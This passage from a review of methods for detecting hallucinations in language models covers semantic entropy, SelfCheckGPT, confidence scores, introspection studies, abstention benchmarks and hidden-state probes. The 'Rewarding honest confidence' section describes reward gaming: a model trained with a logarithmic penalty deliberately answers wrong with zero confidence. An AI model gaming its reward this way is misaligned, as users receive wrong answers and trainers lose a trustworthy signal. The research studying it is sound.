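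The objection also affects the experiment with misleading passages, because EU was the uncertainty measure that stayed low or fell. Adding a passage changes and lengthens the prompt, which might change $c$ for reasons unrelated to the answer. The president example suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result, since the false claim also raised the first token's probability.

### Grouping repeated answers by meaning

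Repeating the question offers a way around the problem of wording. Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy, the main score in their *Nature* study, in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
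3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$, the last step is

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer implied another. They also tested a discrete version for models whose probabilities aren't available. This version replaces $P(C_i)$ with the share of sampled answers in group $i$, and it performed about as well.

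Suppose that a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, with five answers of KRAS G12C, three of G12D and two of G12V. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.5\log 0.5+0.3\log 0.3+0.2\log 0.2)\approx 1.03$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so in this example the right answer, G12C, gets the same 1.03 as the wrong ones. A system can use the score to decide whether to show an answer, but it must compare the sizes of the groups to choose between answers.

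Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The procedure put these in separate groups, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Entropy computed on the exact wording, usually the worse method, correctly did not flag it.

### How well it worked without context

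Farquhar and colleagues ran their main test on six models from the Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model gave one-sentence answers to 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), questions from Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary math problems (SVAMP).

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. Grouping answers by meaning therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.10. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

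However, the prompts contained no passages. Some of these question sets come with supporting text, but the researchers left it out because the models made too few errors with it. The 0.790 therefore measures how well semantic entropy detects gaps in parametric knowledge, and gives no direct evidence about answers that rely on retrieved text.

Long answers need another step because two biographies of the same person can differ without disagreeing. One might describe the person's family where the other describes their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into separate claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions.

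They tested this method on 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people. The method had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But P(True) had slightly higher accuracy once the system rejected the 20% of claims that looked least reliable.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had already used repeated answers to check long texts, and in a more direct way. Their method samples 20 further passages from the same prompt and scores each sentence of the original by how well the new passages support it. They tried five ways of measuring support, from simple word statistics to asking another language model. In the last version, the language model sees one sampled passage and says whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average:

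$$S=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20}x_n$$

If 14 passages support a sentence, five don't and one reply is unclear, the sentence scores 0.275. Higher scores indicate a likely error.

This version can score a true but minor detail as badly as an invented one, because a passage that never mentions the detail doesn't support it. The question-based method avoids this by asking a specific question about each claim, so every new answer has to address it. A variant of SelfCheckGPT that uses a smaller entailment model partly solves the problem by comparing only the evidence for agreement and contradiction.

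Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages about people and other subjects with Wikipedia articles. GPT-3 wrote the passages, and human annotators marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly false. The results use the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores the share of sentences of the kind sought. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) provides the last row of this table:

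| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |

Repeated answers clearly outperformed token probabilities here, but the passages suited the method. GPT-3 had invented many of them entirely, and an invented life story is likely to differ each time the model generates it. *SelfCheck-Eval* also applied SelfCheckGPT to solutions of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The entailment version's score for ranking whole texts by accuracy fell from 74.1 on the Wikipedia-style passages to 5.3 on the AIME solutions.

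### Errors that come back every time

Repetition can reveal an error only if the answers vary. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a small Qwen model. The model phrased its answers to an opinion question in many ways but always took the same position, so grouping the answers by meaning correctly removed the apparent uncertainty. On a math question, it gave the same wrong result every time, so semantic entropy was low even though the hidden state resembled those of uncertain answers.

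In the experiment by Tan and colleagues that separated repeated errors from varying ones, semantic entropy was close to chance at detecting Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on trivia questions, and it did no better with the other three models. Across the four models and two question sets, its AUROC on repeated errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Six of the eight values were below 0.5, which means that in those cases semantic entropy tended to rate right answers as less reliable than wrong ones.

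The way the errors were selected explains much of this. Every repeated error had to have the same meaning in 15 samples, so its semantic entropy will usually be zero. The right answers weren't selected this way. Suppose all the errors and 90% of the right answers have an entropy of zero. When an error is compared with one of those right answers, the tie counts as half. When it is compared with one of the other right answers, the result counts as zero because the right answer has the higher entropy. The AUROC is then 0.45.

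The mean log-probability of the tokens wasn't much better, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.63. This is unsurprising, because a model that gives the same answer 16 times probably assigns it a high probability.

The same limitation may explain why semantic entropy scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on TruthfulQA in Ma and colleagues' tests. TruthfulQA is full of popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned a misconception will tend to repeat it. Ma and colleagues instead suggest that sampling methods fail to recognize questions with several right answers.

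Some confident errors do not come from misconceptions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that models could reliably answer. As in the 2024 experiments on errors despite knowledge, they altered the prompts for questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, here by adding a short introduction, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project.

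One study measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the second most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, it chose the threshold that misclassified the fewest answers in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have rejected more right answers, many of which were already classed as uncertain.

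Models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, gave their errors higher probabilities. In one test with the original version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more. With the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Larger size didn't help in Gemma 2, where the 27-billion-parameter version's errors showed at least as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version's.

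To test whether these errors were random noise, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues checked whether two different introductions produced the same ones. Of the trivia questions on which Mistral 7B made a confident error under at least one introduction, 28% had a confident error under both. Same-sized random subsets of the model's errors overlapped by only 5%. Something about particular questions evidently makes a model likely to be confidently wrong.

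Deliberately misleading context produces the same pattern. If a false passage gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97 on each draw, all ten samples will repeat that answer about 74% of the time, and semantic entropy will be zero in those cases. One different answer among the ten would raise it only to 0.33. Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla don't report semantic entropy for the wrong answers their misleading passages produced. It would probably be low for most of them, because each passage supported one wrong answer. A model's own earlier mistake can have a similar effect. Chakrabarti found lower semantic entropy for later false claims, although that result has other possible explanations.

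Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, agree that token entropy and semantic entropy both fail to detect consistent, confident errors. As a remedy, they propose expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bands of confidence. This measure can show that a model is too confident in general, but not which answer is wrong, because it averages over many answers that someone has already graded.

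### Doing without the extra samples

Methods that use repeated answers are incomplete, and they also require much more computation. Semantic entropy requires ten extra answers, and grouping them takes 18 to 90 judgments about whether one answer implies another, depending on the number of groups. SelfCheckGPT requires 20 extra passages. The passages in its test had eight sentences on average, so the version that asks a language model to check each sentence against each extra passage makes about 160 further requests per passage tested.

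Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tried to get similar results from a single answer. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position in the answer.
2. Take the mean of these entropies, $\bar h$, and the largest one, $h_{\max}$.
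3. Find what share of token entropies in a reference collection of answers are no higher than each of the two.
4. Combine the two shares:

$$\text{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\hat F_0$ is the share in step 3. If the mean is at or above 70% of the reference entropies and the maximum is at or above 98% of them, the CES is 0.83. Because the score includes the maximum, one very uncertain token can raise it even if the rest of the sentence is predictable.

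Villani and colleagues compared CES with other methods on ten models and eight question sets. They give full results for two of the models, and the next table averages those over the question sets:

| Score | Extra answers? | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| CES | No | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | Yes | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Yes | 0.655 | 0.624 |
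| Kernel Language Entropy | Yes | 0.675 | 0.640 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Yes | 0.648 | 0.588 |

Kernel Language Entropy refines semantic entropy by measuring how similar answers are instead of sorting them into separate groups. It did slightly better than CES for Llama 3 8B and worse for GPT-4o mini. Across all 80 combinations of model and question set, Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between CES and the best methods that use several answers.

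Although perplexity (first row) is the oldest and simplest score in the table, it did almost as well as CES for both models. For GPT-4o mini it beat semantic entropy by nearly 0.10, the reverse of what the *Nature* results would suggest. There may be several reasons, since the two studies used different models, graders and sampling. One may be that newer models repeat more of their errors, as one would expect from Tan and colleagues' results for larger models.

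All the AUROCs in the table are also well below 0.790. At 0.678, CES would score a right answer better than a wrong one only about two times in three.

The researchers used the same 500 answers to build the reference collection and to test CES, which could have inflated its results. However, the version in the table used no correctness labels, and a version whose reference collection contained only right answers did almost exactly as well. More importantly, CES becomes weaker for answers of fewer than ten tokens, which include many names and dates. It also can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones when both have the same token entropies. Villani and colleagues give models trained on incorrect data as an example.

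CES needs token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't supply, and LogTokU needs logits. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tries to solve this by training a second model to imitate the first one's answers, then treating the imitator's logits as evidence, as LogTokU does. But those logits reflect the imitator's training as well as the original model's. Manakul and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler version, using Llama without special training to score GPT-3's text, and it did noticeably worse than using GPT-3's own probabilities. If a model's hidden states are available, a probe can instead learn to predict semantic entropy from a single answer.

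None of these shortcuts helps with repeated errors, because they all aim to measure the same model's uncertainty with less computation. Comparing its answers with a different model's may be more useful. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Sampling answers from both models would expose many of these disagreements, but it would require 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

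Tan and colleagues found a way to use the second model with less computation. It processes the question and the first model's answer once, without generating text, and a probe on its hidden states helps to judge the answer. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated trivia errors from 0.792 to 0.847.

The models' mistakes overlap little on questions asked without context, but a false passage could lead two models to the same mistake. In Jeripity Venkata's larger test, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always followed the planted falsehoods, so agreement between two models that have read the same passage would be weak evidence that the answer is right.

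## Asking the model whether its answer is right

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times might still label that answer wrong when asked whether it is right, and asking takes only one short request. The table shows the three common ways to ask, applied to the Boardwalk club question, whose right answer is Oasis.

| Method | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Question: Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? Proposed answer: The Stone Roses. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False? | The probability of "(A)" |
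| P(IK), for "I know" | Question: Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | A number from an extra output that researchers add to the model |
| Stated confidence | How likely are you to answer this question correctly? Reply with a percentage. Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? | The percentage the model writes |

P(True) is the estimated probability that a particular answer is right, while P(IK) is the probability, estimated before the model answers, that it will get the question right. Stated confidence can serve either purpose, and it is the only one of the three that can be measured from text alone. A model can state its confidence in words as well as numbers. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its earlier answer and offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability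 below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9.

### The first large tests

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK), using Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Larger models judged their answers better, and this ability grew faster with size than their ability to answer.

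Showing the model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them also helped. For a question about the third US president, the model might see "Thomas Jefferson" twice and three other names once each. Because this method uses several answers to the same question, it is probably, like semantic entropy, weak at detecting errors that the model repeats.

For P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the ideal output was about 0.67. This target is the chance that the model answers correctly, which isn't always the same as whether it knows the answer. They credit Owain Evans with the example of a model that, when asked for a composite number, names a random number between 1 and 100 and is right about 75% of the time.

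They trained P(IK) first on trivia alone and then on four kinds of question. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic but poorly to story completion, where the model gave low scores to everything. The arithmetic result is also the easiest to explain without self-knowledge, because sums with longer numbers are obviously harder.

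### When the prompt contains helpful text

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on questions without passages, then tested it with passages in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Articles also raised the average P(IK) on trivia questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones.

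The rise was appropriate, because a model given the article is more likely to answer correctly. But it doesn't show what in the article raised the score. The model may have found "Idaho" in the text, or it may only have recognized that the text was about a rodeo hall of fame founded in 2013. Deleting the state's name from the article would help distinguish these explanations. If P(IK) stayed near 78%, the model would only be recognizing text on the right subject.

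In an experiment with math problems, correct hints raised P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer. Hints taken from other problems lowered it, so the model wasn't simply reacting to extra text. Wrong hints gave lower scores than correct ones but still partly misled the model. These wrong hints were the same model's failed solutions, so this is another case of a model's own errors acting as misleading context. The problems it failed may also have been harder than average, which would lower P(IK) regardless of the hint.

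A false article would probably make P(IK) more misleading. An article that placed the hall of fame in Montana would match the question just as well, and it would also contain an answer, though a wrong one. P(IK) could then rise to 78% while the chance of a right answer fell almost to zero. The models in Setiawan's experiment made a similar mistake when they treated a planted falsehood as sufficient information. Training P(IK) on false passages might help, but the model could learn to lower its score only if something in the passage or in its parametric knowledge indicated that the passage was false.

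A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a passage. Youchao Zhou and colleagues found that the calibration of this confidence with irrelevant passages depended on how they asked the model for it.

### What a model learns when it learns to predict its accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, investigated what lies behind a good confidence score. They used multiple-choice questions, because the probabilities of the options show exactly how a model would answer. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. The concentration of its answers, which they call output consistency, is

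$$C = 1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random. In these invented examples, option A is right:

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 each | 0.25 | 0 |

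The second row shows a confident error. A score that tracks accuracy would be low for this answer, but one that tracks concentration would be as high as for the right answer in the first row.

Yax and colleagues copied ten small open models and added a small number of trainable weights and an output between 0 and 1 to each copy. They trained these additions to predict the original model's accuracy on each question before it answered. They used five sets of questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, and kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of training. The trained copies could no longer answer questions, so they could only predict the original's accuracy.

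Before training, the percentages the models wrote had almost no relation to their accuracy on the held-out topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The first figure may be unfairly low, because the chat models received raw text without their usual formatting and had only five tokens to reply. It is also based on written percentages, whereas the second figure is based on a trained output.

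For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained score correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It strongly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the level of a random guess, although the model's true accuracy was often much lower.

On arithmetic the order was reversed, and the correlation was higher with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84). But when Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models again followed concentration. Models trained on science or medicine followed concentration on every set, including new topics in the subject they were trained on.

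Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a test question resembles the training questions. To check this, they measured the distance in meaning from each test question to its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely the score matched concentration rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains about a quarter of the variation. Arithmetic may also be a special case, because the digits show how hard a problem is and because the held-out problems were easy multiplications that fell between categories in the training data.

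The order of learning fits their explanation. The models picked up concentration early in training and learned their accuracy on individual training questions only later. Yax and colleagues compare the later learning to an outside observer noticing which subjects someone is good at.

They also moved the added output from the end of the network to the middle, to check whether it was simply copying the final probabilities. It still tracked concentration about as well, but it lost most of its advantage in tracking accuracy on arithmetic.

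On unfamiliar questions, the trained score mostly reproduces a quantity that researchers can compute directly from the option probabilities, which suggests that training may not expose repeated errors. Yax and colleagues conclude that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside". The same reasoning suggests that a false passage would raise the score by concentrating the model's answers on the option the passage supports, but they tested only questions without passages.

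### Keeping the ability to answer

A copy that can only judge is awkward to use, so Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained a single model to both judge and answer. Before answering, the model chooses whether to solve a problem itself or pass it to a stronger system. To label questions as solvable or not, they sampled five answers to each. A math problem counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

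They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write the correct choice, with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own choices and gets a reward of +1 or −1. Macro F1 averages a score for each of the two choices, so a model can't do well by always making the same one. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on math:

| Training | Macro F1 | Problem-solving ability kept |
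|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the choice alone | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Fine-tuning with its own explanations | 0.65 | 95.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% |

Reinforcement learning did slightly better than semantic entropy (0.75) and simple agreement (0.78), which both need five full answers. Its advantage was less consistent in science, where Qwen3-14B scored 0.57 with reinforcement learning and 0.61 when fine-tuned with its own explanations.

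The math labels are generous, however. A model that solves a problem only one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries. Its choice to attempt the problem could then be scored as correct even when its answer is wrong, so a good score doesn't mean the choice detects individual errors well.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to state a calibrated percentage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a method called RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

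$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right, and its value is then $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating $p$ as its confidence. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, a stated confidence of 70% scores 0.49 on average, while a stated confidence of 100% scores 0.40.

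Using the logarithmic score as the penalty can train a model to give wrong answers. This score also rewards honest confidence, but a model that has a 30% chance of being right, and says so, would get −0.31 on average. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. In a toy experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with the logarithmic score did this on nearly every question, so its calibration was almost perfect but its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and the average calibration error was 0.02.

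*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty prevents this trick because it has an upper limit. The penalty's weight matters too. If it counted double, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.12 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer would again score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) similarly warns that rewarding calibration alone can encourage wrong answers or abstentions.

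Newer methods keep the Brier penalty but change what it applies to. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while it reasons. All of these rewards need reference answers, so the model learns its calibration on a particular set of questions. Yax and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, but their results are good reason to test such models on subjects far from the training questions and to count confident errors separately.

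### Could another model do just as well?

Asking a model whether its answer is right would be most valuable if the model had information about itself that no outsider could get by studying its behavior. Philosophers call this privileged access. The usual test is to train two models on the same examples of the first model's behavior, then compare how well they predict what the first model does in new cases.

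In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of answers they would give, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's. More training data didn't close the gap. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training, its predictions matched the new behavior better than the old.

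The advantage disappeared in the test closest to misleading context, where the models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) offered another explanation for the original result: a model may predict itself well only because no other model resembles it as closely. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differed only in its random starting point. However, unlike Binder and colleagues, they didn't train the models to predict themselves.

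A model's statements about itself can also be based on clues in the text that anyone could read. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could report their own temperature setting. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting was. Stated confidence could be unreliable in the same way if the model based it on how assured its answer sounds.

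Later results still conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior more than other models' explanations did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect them, and found that each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model predicts itself better because it has the same learned concepts as the model it is predicting, which doesn't require any awareness of how it processes text.

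Whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model, so judging it differs from predicting how the model will behave. Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, in two models trained on different text. The average P(IK) was 0.463 for model A and 0.409 for model B on trivia questions that only A got right, and 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B on those that only B got right. The scores therefore contained a small amount of information specific to each model.

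Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found even less of an advantage for a model judging itself. They trained models to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B's 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answered about 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done about as well. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, presumably because it knew more of the facts.

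*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) may explain why a model's advantage in predicting its own correctness is so hard to find. The study predicted whether a model's answers were correct from its own hidden states and from those of other models. Over all questions, another model's states usually predicted correctness just as well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other. When only one model was right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in math.

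Testing only on questions where one model is right and the other is wrong exaggerates the advantage, because any sign that the other model will succeed then predicts the wrong result for the model being judged. Still, the difference would be hard to explain unless the states held some information specific to each model. A model seems to have a little privileged information about which facts it can recall, but rarely enough to beat a better-informed judge.

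A record of past performance may be more useful. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge answers, using graded answers from eight models. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to multiple-choice questions, it had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a judge trained only on Llama's answers, 0.807 for P(True) and 0.805 for stated confidence. The judge trained on all eight models transferred well to new models but less well to new sets of questions.

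### Wrong answers and abstention in leading models

The tests above mostly used small models. For the largest ones, public evidence comes mainly from benchmarks that count how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. One of the best known is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate, as arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) describes it, covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly:

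$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{declined}}$$

This rate is easy to misread. Suppose that a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Decline half of all questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 40% |
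| Decline half of the would-be errors | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% |

Only the last policy requires the model to recognize its errors, yet declining at random gives a much lower hallucination rate. A better guide for users is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model chooses to answer.

In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev listed hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Giving more right answers evidently didn't guarantee a low rate. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 gave the largest share of right answers of any model tested but ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

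Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did far better, with a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the benchmark. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the rate is defined as before, the model answered at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly, and fewer than one in twenty of the answers it gave were wrong. Even if the 4.2% is a share of all questions, at most 9% of the answers it gave were wrong.

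A model that declined at random could achieve this only by having the right answer to more than 90% of the questions. That seems unlikely, since Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier leader, got 70.8% right, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. Gemini 4 Carbon can therefore probably identify many of the questions it would get wrong. But AA-Omniscience tests recall, and a model that declines when it can't recall a fact may still answer confidently after reading a false passage.

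Abstention also varies between versions of the same model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower on right answers minus wrong ones. A model that abstains often can still make many errors. On deliberately obscure questions in 12 languages, Mythos Preview replied "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time. If the remaining replies were right, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong.

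Models also still make errors on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get such questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a top score of 92.4%, for a model from another company. That model failed at least once on about one easy question in thirteen.

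## Classifiers trained on hidden states

Yax and colleagues trained extra weights inside a copy of a model to predict the model's accuracy. A probe is simpler because it leaves the model unchanged. It converts a hidden state that the model already computes into a probability that the answer is right.

### Building a probe

The usual recipe has six steps:

1. Ask the model several hundred questions or more and save its answers.
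2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Choose a layer and a token, and save the hidden state at that position for every answer.
4. Split the questions into a training set and a test set, keeping all answers to the same question together.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the training set.
6. Compute the AUROC on the test set.

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

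$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the fitted weights were 1.2 and −0.8 with a constant of 0.1. A hidden state of (1.0, 0.5) gives a total of 0.9 and a probability of 0.71. A hidden state of (0.2, 1.5) gives a total of −0.86 and a probability of 0.30.

Fitting means finding the weights that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[z_i\log p_i+(1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

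where $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part is large when the probe is confident and mistaken. The second part keeps the weights small, which helps because there are so many of them.

A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe can easily have more weights than training answers, which lets it memorize the training set. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to this model's answers to about 200 trivia questions. The probe's AUROC was a perfect 1.000 on those answers, but only its AUROC of 0.848 on questions left out of the fitting is evidence that it can detect errors.

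Researchers also need to choose the layer using data outside the test set, since the best of 32 layers will score well partly by luck. The type of classifier seems to matter less. Tran got the same discrimination from a small neural network as from logistic regression, and *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.868 for plain logistic regression on hidden states when the training and test questions come from the same set. But *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies on both sides of this question, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) improved on linear probes by adding trainable vectors to the prompt.

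### From true statements to the model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell popularized the method in 2023 with a classifier called SAPLMA. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they fed true and false statements to two models with about 7 billion parameters and recorded the hidden states at five layers. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on a sixth. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), SAPLMA predicted truth better than methods based on the models' output.

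However, these were prepared statements rather than the models' own answers, which probably makes the task easier. A model may assign a low probability to a false sentence that someone else wrote, whereas it assigned its own wrong answer a high enough probability to generate it.

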